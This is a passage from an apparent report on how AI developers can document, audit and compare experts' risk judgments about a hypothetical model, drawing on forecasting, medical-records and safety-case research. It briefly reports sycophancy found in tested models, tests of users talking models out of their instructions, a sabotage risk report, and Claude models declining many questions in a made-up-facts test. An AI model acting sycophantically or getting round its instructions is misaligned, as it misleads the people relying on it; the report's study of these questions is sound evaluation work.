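Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group and calculated Brier scores, which measure the squared error of a probability. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. The group that answered for accuracy scored 0.277, the one that answered for process scored 0.330, and the one that answered for both scored 0.297. On yes-or-no questions, the gap between the best and worst of these scores is like the gap between always giving 63% to what happened and always giving 59%. The differences between individual forecasters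 were smaller, but the advantage of answering for accuracy grew over the season.

Another group that was not held accountable for anything did much worse, at 0.411. This comparison is weaker because Chang and colleagues recruited that group separately and gave it neither training nor feedback. The lack of training probably mattered little, since untrained forecasters who were held accountable for accuracy did as well as trained ones, but the lack of feedback may have mattered a lot.

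People who had to answer for how they made their forecasts (the process group) wrote more persuasive reasons than people who had to answer only for accuracy (the outcome group). Other forecasters changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after reading the process group's reasons, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group's. The changes usually improved accuracy, and by about the same amount whichever group had written the reasons. Readers therefore learned more overall from the process group, although its own forecasts were the least accurate of the three groups. The third group, which had to answer for both, was almost as persuasive as the process group and much closer in accuracy to the outcome group.

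This is encouraging for a developer that wants both good judgments and useful records, but the forecasters had more than 130 questions with clear answers. Heron's developer can hold assessors accountable for accuracy when they predict which bugs customers will find, but for a catastrophe that has never happened, it has to rely on examining their process.

### Giving weight to irrelevant facts

Accountability can make people use too much information as well as too little. Earlier experiments by Tetlock and others found that people who expected to justify their judgments relied less on first impressions and were less overconfident. In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) suspected that the same careful thinking would make judgments worse when most of the evidence was worthless.

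In one experiment, 160 students predicted the university grades of a student called Robert. Some learned only how many hours a week he studied, which was either 3 or 31. Others also learned that he was cheerful, played tennis a few times a month, or had never dated anyone for longer than two months. People in a preliminary test had judged these extra facts useless for predicting grades. Adding them still pulled predictions towards the average, which psychologists call the dilution effect.

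Among students who expected anonymity, the average prediction's distance from the mean fell from 0.58 grade points to 0.32. Among those who expected a recorded interview about their judgments, it fell from 0.62 to 0.11. This second group had almost stopped using the number of hours Robert studied. The pattern was the same when the students estimated how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser.

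When the extra facts did support a high or low grade, the accountable students made more extreme predictions than the anonymous students, so they were not just choosing a safe answer in the middle. But they worked hard to find meaning in every fact. One decided that Robert's short relationships showed emotional instability, which would hurt his grades, and another thought his cheerfulness showed superficiality.

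It may be unfair to call this an error, because people normally assume that nobody would mention Robert's tennis without a reason. Tetlock and Boettger tried to prevent that assumption by warning participants that the information might not be useful. Heron's assessors could easily make the same assumption about a file their company compiled for them. Suppose the only informative fact in the file is that Heron failed every job longer than a day. An assessor who has to defend a verdict may feel obliged to discuss Heron's polite tone and popularity with early users too, and become less sure of a conclusion that the failures alone would have justified.

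### The option that is easiest to defend

Florian Artinger and colleagues call a decision defensive when a manager thinks one option is best for the organisation but picks another to protect themselves in case something goes wrong. In a survey they published in 2019, 950 managers in a public administration reported that about a quarter of their most important decisions were defensive. The true share could be higher, since few people like to admit this. The survey also can't show how often the same managers would have chosen differently if nobody had held them to account.

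In an experiment for *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt answerable to, rather than the most accurate information. Doctors face a similar temptation when they write notes with a possible lawsuit in mind.

If a release goes wrong, a manager at an AI company can defend the decision by pointing to good test scores. A manager who blocks a release because testers feel uneasy has little to point to, since nobody sees the harm that did not happen. OpenAI's decision to launch its GPT-4o update in April 2025 fits this pattern, although there is no evidence that the managers privately agreed with the testers. After a public failure, delay may become easier to defend than release, but how easy a choice is to defend has little to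 do with whether the next model is safe.

### Writing the record for Heron

Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments with people who assess AI models. Most of the participants were students or volunteer forecasters, and little depended on their answers. Any advice for Heron's developer is therefore an inference, and a few of the steps below would need testing before a company relied on them.

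Before assessors first use Heron, the developer should probably tell them that they will have to explain their verdicts. Anthropic did roughly the opposite in its Opus 4.6 survey, when it followed up with five employees who had already answered and who knew from the form which answer the company expected. Some of them may have misread the question, but people who already have a position and know what their audience thinks have little incentive to reconsider the evidence.

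Assessors could write their notes straight after each session with Heron and give their verdict later. The face experiments do not show whether the harm came from describing the robber too late or from choosing a photograph too soon after the description, but this timing avoids both.

It is harder to find a reader whose views the assessors do not know. They know that their managers hope to release Heron in six weeks, and they can look up what most outside critics think. The developer could assemble a panel of well-informed readers who disagree, and choose one at random after the assessor has finished writing. An assessor who might have to convince either a sceptic or an enthusiast has less to gain from leaning towards one.

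The experiments seem to conflict about whether assessors should record an impression before their reasons. The jam studies suggest they should, before the search for reasons changes the impression. But in the political experiment, people who had taken a position used their reasons to defend it. These findings may be compatible, because people did this only when they were accountable. When people expected anonymity, their thinking was about as complex after stating a position as before.

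An assessor could therefore first give a probability under a code number that nobody at the company can trace, knowing that nobody will ask for a justification. The assessor would then write down the evidence on both sides, and only then give a signed verdict. With just seven or sixteen assessors, colleagues might guess who wrote what, so an outside organisation should hold the codes. An auditor could compare the private and signed probabilities without knowing anyone's name. If the average chance that Heron has reached the threshold fell from 30% in the private answers to 10% in the signed ones, the auditor would want to know whether the assessors had found better evidence or had written what their readers wanted.

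To limit dilution, the form could ask assessors, for each fact they cite, how much their probability would change if that fact were false. Facts that wouldn't change it could go in an appendix, where an auditor can still find them. Requiring a comment on every test would probably make dilution worse.

Auditors should also be careful about rewarding good writing. In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, the quality of people's explanations had almost no relation to how accurate they were. An assessor who writes "something is off, and I can't say what" may have noticed a real fault. If auditors treat that answer as a failure to do the job, assessors will learn to give a reason even when it isn't the real one.

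The developer could test whether writing down reasons makes its own staff's predictions better or worse, at least on questions whose answers are soon known. For example, assessors would predict whether users will complain about Heron's tone in the first month, once before writing their reasons and once afterwards. After a few dozen such questions, the outside organisation could compare the Brier scores of the two sets of predictions. If the first set were consistently better, the developer would have good grounds to give private impressions more weight on similar questions.

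## What medical records show about documentation written for auditors

The longest of the accountability experiments lasted ten months, whereas American doctors have been recording their reasoning for outsiders for decades. Their notes are now on computers, so researchers can count the words. The notes have grown so much that doctors call the problem "note bloat", which means growth through copied and defensive text that hides the important information.

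### How the notes acquired more readers

Doctors first wrote notes to remind themselves of their findings and to inform colleagues. *Clinical Documentation in the 21st Century* (Kuhn, Basch and colleagues, 2015), a position paper for the American College of Physicians, describes how these notes gained other readers. In the early twentieth century, leading hospitals introduced forms so that they could analyse their records. Doctors complained that the forms left out their speculations and uncertainties, and began writing in the margins and on the backs. Courts came to trust notes written at the time more than memory, so doctors had reason to list even the symptoms they had looked for and not found.

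Billing changed medical notes the most. A difficult case takes more thought and should cost more, but outsiders cannot observe that thought. Kuhn and colleagues explain that the American billing guidelines of 1995 and 1997 were a response to the lack of an "externally verifiable measure" of this work. The guidelines tied the price of a visit to what the doctor had documented. *Evaluating Billing Code Distributions in the Emergency Department* (2025) describes numerical standards that encouraged copying and box-ticking.

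An AI developer that wants outsiders to check its experts' judgment has much the same problem as American medicine. Outsiders there checked the parts of medical records that they could count, and doctors produced more of them. Software then let doctors do this with almost no effort. A template can insert a full set of normal examination findings or a patient's whole medication list, and a doctor can paste in yesterday's note and change a few lines.

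### Counting the repeated words

Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021), in *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, analysed 2.7 million notes from a university medical centre in Oregon. The median note grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. Over the same period, the median share of text identical to the author's previous note about the patient rose from 47.9% to 58.8%. If a typical note had both medians, its new text grew from about 210 words to 265, while the repeated text readers had to search through doubled from about 190 to 380. In 2018 clinicians typed only 29% of the text. Another 56% came from templates, and the rest was copied.

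In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) looked for text repeated from any earlier note about the same patient, whoever wrote it. Their program checked every run of ten consecutive words in each note and marked those words as duplicates if the same run had appeared before. In 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system, where the average patient's record was more than half as long as *Hamlet*, 50.1% of the words were duplicates.

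The share of duplicated text rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Part of this rise may be an artefact, because the collection began in 2015 and the first notes in it had few earlier ones to match. The overall figure could be too low, since the method misses paraphrases.

*U.S. doctors saddled with four times the amount of note taking* (White, 2018) reports that American notes were on average four times as long as notes written in other countries with software from the same company, Epic. In 2019 American clinicians spent about 90 minutes a day using Epic's software, compared with 59 minutes for clinicians elsewhere. The three doctors who compared the notes blamed text that Americans add for compliance and payment. The software alone can't explain the gap. Countries also differ in how often patients sue and how staff divide the work, so billing may not explain all of it.

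### What the copying does

In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) studied notes from an intensive care unit. Junior doctors' notes grew 21% longer between 2017 and 2022, while the share they typed or dictated themselves fell from 18% to 9%. In a note of median length, the doctor's own text fell from about 1,650 characters to about 1,000.

A reviewer then compared the copied text in 173 notes with test results, drug charts and orders, and found 521 errors. Most of the notes (86%) had at least one. One note still recorded that a patient's oxygen reading had improved and that doctors were stopping a heart drug, although the reading had since fallen and they had restarted the drug.

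These figures probably make copying look worse than it is. The reviewer could not see the typed or templated text, so some of the information counted among the 320 omissions may have been there. For the same reason, nobody can tell whether typed text contained fewer errors. Longer notes did not have more errors in total. Notes with a larger share of copied text had more out-of-date statements, though the correlation was weak (0.22).

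There is less direct evidence that bloat harms patients. Grattan and colleagues cite studies that link heavy duplication to hospital readmissions and infections, but sicker patients stay longer and accumulate more copied notes, so the copying may not be the cause. Rule and colleagues did not study patient outcomes. The bloat is well established, and it plausibly causes doctors to miss things, but how often is unclear.

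### The rule changed and the notes stayed long

On January 1, 2021, the US government's health insurance agency stopped requiring doctors to document a patient's history and a physical examination to justify the price of an office visit. The price now depended on how difficult the medical decisions were or how much time the doctor spent. The change was meant to reduce unnecessary documentation and the need for audits. If the old rule had been the main reason for long notes, the notes should have become shorter.

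Apathy (2022), in *Impact of E/M Guidelines on Billing & Notes*, compared the records of 303,547 clinicians before and after the change. Billing changed immediately, and the share of visits charged at the highest level rose by more than a fifth. Notes stayed the same length for the first four months. Bartelt, Joyce and colleagues (2023), researchers at Epic, found in *Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain ‘Bloated’* that the average note was 8.1% longer in April 2023 than in May 2020, though about 40% of clinicians had shortened theirs. Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Electronic Health Record Use*, found that doctors in four specialties who used a rival company's software were saving 7 to 16 seconds per visit a year after the change.

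This is an imperfect natural experiment. The rule changed nationwide on the same day, so there was no comparison group. It also changed during a pandemic, and notes might have grown even faster under the old rule. Doctors still had to think about lawsuits, too. In a commentary for Penn LDI, a health policy institute, Apathy suggested that habits formed over years of practice may take longer to change.

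The way notes grow may also make them hard to shorten. Among clinicians who shortened their notes, more than half of the reduction came from shorter templates, but Apathy found that they saved time mainly by typing less. Template text takes almost no time to insert, so a doctor saves little time by deleting it, even though leaving it in makes more work for whoever reads the note.

The reform may still have improved what doctors wrote. Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2025) surveyed 87 primary care doctors at a Californian medical centre for *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes*. 84% said they now spent less time and effort on the routine checklist of symptoms, and 27% said they spent more on the part of the note where they explain what they think is wrong and what to do about it. The time they thought they had saved was unrelated to the time the software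 recorded. But a note can become more useful without becoming shorter, and a word count would not detect that.

A regulator or developer designing a form for AI assessors should therefore be slow to add required headings, because people may keep writing the text they learned to write for a heading even after it is no longer required.

### When patients began to read

In April 2021, American patients gained quick access to nearly everything in their records, which gave doctors another reader to think about. *For Whom the Note Scrolls* (Wise, 2024) reviews surveys of how doctors responded. About two thirds of the oncologists in a Swedish survey said they had become more restrictive about what they wrote in their notes. In a large American survey, 21% of specialists and 26% of primary care doctors said they had changed how they recorded differential diagnoses, the lists of conditions they were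 still considering. More than a fifth of the doctors thought their notes had become less valuable to other clinicians.

A differential diagnosis records suspicions that a doctor has not yet confirmed or ruled out. An auditor would most like to see similar records from Heron's assessors, but assessors who expect outsiders to read their notes might leave such suspicions out.

These are doctors' own accounts. *Open notes sounds great, but will a provider's documentation change?*, a study that measured the notes themselves, reports that cancer specialists' progress notes became about 500 characters longer after patients gained access. The section containing the doctor's assessment grew by about 160. Doctors can write more while being more guarded, so both findings may be right. Opening the notes also helped patients remember their treatment plans better and trust their doctors more. Most doctors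 who changed how they wrote did so to avoid upsetting patients, whereas an AI company's staff might do so to protect a release.

### Records that help the next reader

Some documentation improves care. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), by Starmer and colleagues, reports on a structured handover called I-PASS that was introduced at nine hospitals. At each change of shift, junior doctors covered the same points in the same order, including how ill the patient was, what still needed doing and what might go wrong. The doctor taking over then repeated the main points back. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. The programme also included training and observation, so the form may not explain all of the improvement. Unlike a billing note, though, the form had a reader who had to act on it that night.

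Templates can also improve notes. Rule and colleagues cite a study at several hospitals in which junior doctors wrote shorter, more timely and better notes after receiving a standard template and some teaching. Designers of such templates avoid importing long lists automatically and leave space for the doctor's own thinking.

Doctors may also have good reason to write long notes. Steinkamp and colleagues argue that doctors copy because their software requires a new document for every visit. An important fact from March will be hard to find by June unless somebody carries it forward. Records of phone calls repeat little, but they average only 42 new words each, so a reader has to open about a dozen to find 500 new words. A ban on copying would scatter more information across separate notes like these. Steinkamp and colleagues would prefer a single document that everyone edits, with a history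 of the changes.

For Heron, the developer could keep one file on each suspected weakness and let assessors add to it. An auditor could then follow the history of a suspicion without reading the same background in twelve memos.

### Notes drafted by AI

AI scribes are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note. They could reduce bloat or make it worse, and early results are mixed. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (2026) compared visits by 100 clinicians with and without a scribe. Notes from visits with a scribe were about 690 characters (roughly 6%) shorter, and clinicians spent 57 seconds less per patient using the record system. They also spent nine seconds more per patient on documentation after their shifts. The comparison was not randomised. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (2026), a review of such research, warns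 that a note may be shorter because the scribe was efficient or because it left out something important.

In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (2026), assessors scored 18 pairs of notes, each with one note by an AI and one by a clinician for the same appointment. The AI's notes averaged 4.56 out of 5 for thoroughness, compared with 3.94 for the clinicians' notes. The AI's notes were also better organised, but scored slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83), a difference that may be chance with so few pairs. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (2025) found doctors' notes modestly better overall, and mentions invented facts and excessive detail as known faults of AI drafts.

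Auditors can quickly see whether a document is thorough and well organised, but they can check its accuracy only against what really happened. If Heron's assessors let a model draft their reports, the company should also keep the transcripts and the assessors' own notes. Clinicians in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* (2025) said that the scribe's drafts helped them recall details they would not have recorded themselves, so a scribe can add to the evidence. But a scribe that works from a conversation will miss a suspicion that nobody says aloud. Wise suggests that doctors should perhaps keep writing the assessment themselves, because writing it makes them think.

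### The aircraft that was "safe anyway"

A safety case is a document that argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. It resembles an AI company's risk report more closely than a medical note does. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, which contractors had worked on in 2004 and 2005, had concluded that the aircraft was safe.

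Charles Haddon-Cave, a British lawyer, investigated the loss for *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and concluded that the safety case had been the best opportunity to prevent it. According to the extracts in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so compiling the safety case became a paperwork and box-ticking exercise. Staff at an AI company that has released twenty models without a catastrophe could easily make the same assumption.

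Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and Safety Cases*, called the result "paper safety". The faults he listed included excessive length, obscure language, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and audits that looked only at process. An auditor who confirmed that Heron's developer had completed every step and signed every form could likewise approve a report that missed the main danger. Haddon-Cave's review covers one disaster, so it can't show how often safety cases fail. He recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" so that authors would not start from the conclusion that the system is safe. Anthropic already calls its periodic document a Risk Report, but a better title will not help much if the authors still expect a reassuring answer.

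### Reading 244 pages about one model

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview has 244 pages, and its August 2026 Risk Report has 186. Readers of these documents, like doctors with a bloated record, have to find a few important facts in a long text. Despite its length, the Mythos Preview card gives only one paragraph to the staff interviews about what caused the acceleration. Anthropic published at least six system cards between April and November 2026, so its staff have good reason to reuse text, and they may add defensive passages for lawmakers, investors and courts.

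The comparison is weaker in other respects. Anthropic isn't paid for each heading it includes, and a team writes each card once instead of filling in twenty in a day. Some of the longest passages, such as the annotated failures from daily work, are also among the most useful, and a page limit might have removed them first.

Clinicians also use a medical note before any auditor reads it, and bloat makes it harder to use. System cards have always been written for outsiders, so the closer equivalent is the notes assessors write for each other while they test a model. If Heron's developer turned those notes into an official record with compulsory headings, the assessors might lose a useful tool, and the auditor would get a less candid document. It would probably be better to let auditors read the working notes as they are and to ask for a separate, short explanation of the verdict.

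Researchers could use Steinkamp and colleagues' ten-word window to measure how much text Anthropic repeats from one card to the next. They would first need to replace every model's name with the same placeholder. Otherwise, a 19-word sentence with a new name in the middle would have only nine unchanged words on either side, and if the sentences around it were new, the program would count all 19 words as new.

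They would also have to separate descriptions of methods and thresholds from findings. A threshold's definition should be the same in every card, and readers need to know when it isn't, as happened with the threshold for novel biological weapons. Repeated findings deserve more suspicion. If a card describes a new model's weaknesses in the same words as the previous model's card, a reviewer could ask for the sessions in which the new model showed them, much as Grattan and colleagues' reviewer compared copied text with drug charts.

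Researchers who count repeated words should also measure how scattered the evidence is, because a company could shorten its system cards by moving evidence elsewhere. They could count the documents a reader must open to find all the published evidence for one decision. For Mythos 5.1's research threshold, a reader needs at least the system card and the August Risk Report.

Researchers could run an experiment to find out whether readers miss anything, which none of these counts would show. They could give 60 outside specialists two hours to identify the strongest published evidence against a card's conclusion. Half would receive the full card, and half would receive a 20-page version with the same evidence on that decision. If readers of the shorter version found the evidence much more often, the extra pages would be making it harder to find.

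## Whether independent experts agree about the same model

An outsider who doubts a developer's verdict on Heron could ask a second expert, preferably one who has not heard the first expert's opinion. If the second expert agrees, the outsider has learned fairly little, because both experts could have made the same mistake, but if they disagree about a question that has a right answer, at least one of them is wrong.

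Disagreement limits how accurate experts can be. When two experts give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, only one is right. If they agree on a fraction *a* of the questions, their average accuracy is therefore at most (1 + *a*) / 2 and at least (1 − *a*) / 2. For example, experts who agree 60% of the time are right at most 80% of the time on average. For experts who always agree, the lower limit is zero, because both could be wrong on every question.

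Agreement can prove little, as estimates from AI models show. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90% of models put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI between 3.5% and 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Developers train the models on much the same text, so the models' agreement is only weak evidence that the true figure is near 10%.

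### Agreement beyond chance

The percentage of cases on which experts agree can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose experts A and B separately judge whether each of 20 models is above or below a capability threshold:

| | B says above | B says below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says above | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A says below | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| Total | 2 | 18 | 20 |

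A and B agree on 17 of the 20 models, or 85%. But A says "below" for 85% of the models and B for 90%. If they chose their verdicts at random in those proportions, both would say "below" for 76.5% of the models and "above" for 1.5%, so they would still agree on 78%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.32

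A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If A and B had each put half the models above the threshold and still agreed on 85%, kappa would have been 0.70. The low kappa in this example reflects a real problem, because the experts agreed on only one of the four models that at least one of them put above the threshold, and those models matter most for safety.

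Kappa can also make experts' agreement look worse than it is. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that kappa can be low or unstable when one label dominates, as often happens in safety evaluation, even when the judges usually agree. With only 20 models, changing just one of B's verdicts to match A's "above" would also raise kappa from 0.32 to 0.61. A developer that compares its experts should therefore publish the whole table.

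### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

The closest study of people who work in AI safety concerns research proposals, not models. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recruited ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for short research projects, and four researchers scored each one from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

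Working alone, the researchers agreed 53% of the time on which of two proposals was better, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. If every pair had a right answer, and the researchers were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, each would have been right about 62% of the time.

The study's main figure for human experts, 77%, is higher because Baig and colleagues selected pairs on which agreement was likely. They kept a pair only if one researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the reference label. The 77% estimates how often the scores of researchers outside that discussion favoured the same proposal. The final set had 92 pairs, and two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the labels.

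Selecting pairs this way makes sense for the study's purpose of testing whether AI models can judge research. The best model matched the labels 60% of the time. But a company cannot leave out the models its experts are unsure about, so 53% may be a better guide to what happens when it asks them about Heron.

The discussions did not clearly increase agreement. Among strongly confident judgments, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% afterwards, but each figure rests on fewer than 80 comparisons, so the rise could be due to chance. Across all judgments, agreement fell from 53% to 49%. The researchers had only about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four to discuss it, which a reader commenting on *TASTE* thought was too little for a considered opinion. Heron's assessors have weeks, so they might agree more, though they would also have more time to see different sides of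 the model.

### Experts who judged the same models

As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic's biology specialists agreed fairly well about Claude Mythos Preview. The median rating of its help was 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Only two biology experts rated it higher, each giving it a 3 for help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. Anthropic did not publish the full set of ratings or an agreement statistic. The specialists came from several fields, so their ratings might differ because they had different conversations with the model, not because they had different opinions of it.

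Several specialists independently concluded that the model helped most where the user knew least. One of them suggested that it may only have seemed that way because people fail to notice errors outside their own field. If so, the specialists agreed because they all missed the same kind of error.

Three psychiatrists who rated AI models' answers agreed much less. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), they rated 360 answers to invented messages about mental health, without being told which of four models had written each one. They practised together for 90 minutes, then rated every answer alone on eight five-point scales. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers, was 0.27 overall and ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on the separate scales. Researchers usually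 call anything below 0.40 poor.

Some of the disagreement came from differences in strictness. One psychiatrist's ratings averaged 4.19 and another's 3.64. On the scale for how clearly the model explained its limits, the stricter one gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Jafari and colleagues attribute this to different clinical philosophies, and their interviews give some support. One psychiatrist always asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, while another worried about safe answers so cold that the person would close the chat. But the stricter psychiatrist barely distinguished between answers on the limits scale, so agreement there would have been low whatever the other two thought.

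Jafari and colleagues also argue that averaging cannot resolve such disagreement, although it does make the scores more stable. The average of the three psychiatrists' ratings had a reliability of 0.53, and by the standard formula the average from about eight similar psychiatrists would reach 0.75, which counts as excellent. But that average would still be a compromise and would not show which philosophy was right.

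People agree much better when they grade specific outputs using definitions they settled beforehand. For *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (2025), three of the authors discussed the labels and some examples, then separately graded the harmfulness of 1,000 answers to programming requests. The kappas between them ranged from 0.91 to 0.95. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated how harmful models' answers were when testers tried to provoke bad behaviour. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of raters, was 0.80 overall, but it ranged from 0.82 for GPT-4o's answers to 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5's. Claude's answers may have been harder to judge, or nearly all of them may have been harmless, which would lower alpha as it lowers kappa.

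Experts who agree about a model's individual answers may still disagree about the model as a whole. Two of Heron's assessors could give every transcript the same grade but disagree about whether the transcripts together show that the model can replace a researcher.

Long agent transcripts seem harder to grade than short answers. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which AI institutes from several governments tested the same two models as agents. Human annotators graded the results and could see the verdicts of two AI judges. UK AISI, the British institute, reports that the AI judges frequently disagreed with the annotators, even though seeing the verdicts should, if anything, have brought the annotators' ratings closer to them. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) suggest that people's differing opinions about a task and its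 context may be one source of inconsistency.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and agreed on some findings. OpenAI (2025) wrote that Anthropic found o3 and OpenAI's other reasoning models robust, which matched OpenAI's internal results. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic was more worried about misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and found some sycophancy in every model it tested except o3.

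The match is weak evidence that the two companies' experts would agree about a close call. OpenAI reported it after seeing Anthropic's results, so the comparison was not blind. Neither company rated how dangerous the other's models were. They also used different tests, and OpenAI warned that it was not aiming for "apples-to-apples comparisons".

A result can depend a lot on who designs the test. In one of OpenAI's tests, users tried to talk a model out of its instructions. The Claude models did slightly better than o3, but people had found the prompts by probing OpenAI's own models, so OpenAI expected Claude to do well. In another test, the Claude models did about as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automated grader.

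### Noise in other professions

If model assessors often disagreed, they would resemble experts in other fields. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, collects evidence of unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be the same. At one insurance company, underwriters separately priced the same risks. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. In an older study the book describes, 208 American federal judges read the same 16 hypothetical cases and unanimously chose prison in only three.

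Doctors' agreement depends heavily on the diagnosis. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the current American manual of mental disorders, in which kappas ranged from 0.20 to 0.78. The doctors in those trials could examine patients, while the psychiatrists in the AI study saw only text.

The insurance executives did not know how noisy their company's judgments were until somebody measured the noise. Managers at an AI company could easily be in the same position, especially if one officer makes the final decision and nobody else independently judges the same evidence.

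Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein distinguish three kinds of noise. Level noise means some people are generally stricter than others. Pattern noise means people differ about which cases are worse. Occasion noise means the same person judges the same case differently on another day. Heron's developer could reduce level noise quite easily by comparing each assessor's rating of Heron with their ratings of earlier models. Pattern noise is harder to remove because the company first has to find out why the assessors disagree.

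### Why two experts differ

Experts may disagree about a model because they have seen different things. One of Heron's assessors might have given it short debugging jobs while another let it work unattended for a weekend. Even people reading the same document can take in different facts. Baig and colleagues recorded their researchers' discussions and had a model, Claude Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements by main cause. In 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both had found it confusing, and in 9% one did not know about earlier work. Together these make up about a third of the disagreements, and better information would probably have settled many of them.

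Another 23% came from different expectations about facts that nobody knew yet, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. More reading would not have settled these differences. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes similar disagreement among experts on AI risk, about whether models can really reason scientifically and how far that ability would help someone build a biological weapon. METR's researchers had unredacted evidence from Anthropic and still found several plausible ways to interpret it.

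Experts may also read the threshold differently. Two biologists with identical opinions of Mythos Preview could have given opposite verdicts if only one took Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons literally. METR's dispute with Anthropic over the Opus 4.6 survey was partly about what respondents thought the question meant. Anthropic also suspected that clarifying the question with respondents would have made its Mythos Preview survey look more reassuring, but this time it did not follow up.

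Finally, experts may agree about the facts and the wording but tolerate different amounts of risk. Suppose an expert thinks that wrongly treating Heron as safe would be *L* times as bad as wrongly treating it as dangerous. That expert should want stronger safeguards whenever the probability that Heron has reached the threshold exceeds 1 / (1 + *L*). The cutoff is 50% for an expert who considers the two mistakes equally bad and 20% for one who considers a missed danger four times as bad. If both put the probability at 30%, only the second should want stronger safeguards.

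OpenAI's tests of Claude are a milder example. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test for made-up facts, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more questions but also made up more facts. People could accept all of these results and still disagree about which company's models did better.

A company should ask its experts for probabilities and set the cutoff for acceptable risk separately, because knowing a lot about AI models does not give a researcher special authority over how much risk the public should bear. In the *TASTE* study, 21% of the disagreements came from how researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility, and more evidence about the proposals would not necessarily have resolved them.

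### A blind panel for Heron

No published study appears to have had independent experts rate the risk of one frontier model without seeing each other's ratings. Anthropic has come closest with reviews of its own arguments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's models was very low, and Anthropic published it with one review by its own staff and another by METR. But the reviewers were judging Anthropic's argument, so they already knew its conclusion.

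Researchers could run a blind study with about 20 experts from different organisations, none of whom had worked on Heron or knew who else was taking part. Smaller studies have already taken some of the necessary precautions. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts graded 100 agent transcripts with the same information as an AI judge, but without seeing its verdicts. For *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), Im and a colleague each graded 120 agent sessions separately before comparing notes, and Im released these initial grades. Both worked for the same company, which the larger study should avoid.

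Each expert would begin with the same file of test scores and transcripts, and would answer three questions:

- How likely is it that Heron has reached the threshold, as the policy words it?
- What did you take the wording to mean?
- Above what probability would you want stronger safeguards?

The organisers would then define the threshold precisely and ask for the probability again. If the answers moved much closer together, the policy's wording probably caused the disagreement, and the developer could fix it. Next, each expert would use Heron for three days on work they chose and give a third probability. If the answers spread out again, the experts' different experiences were probably the cause, and the developer should have its assessors share their transcripts before they reach a verdict.

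Ratings of Heron alone would show how much the experts disagreed, but not whether they could tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. The file should therefore include anonymised transcripts from perhaps ten other models, some much weaker than Heron. One of the ten should appear twice under different names, to show how often an expert gives the same model different ratings.

If the experts gave similar probabilities but very different cutoffs, they would be disagreeing about how much risk to accept, and managers or regulators would have to choose the cutoff. If the probabilities still ranged from 5% to 70% after everybody had read the same file and definition, the company's verdict on Heron would depend heavily on which expert it asked.

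## Structured expert elicitation as a record of judgment

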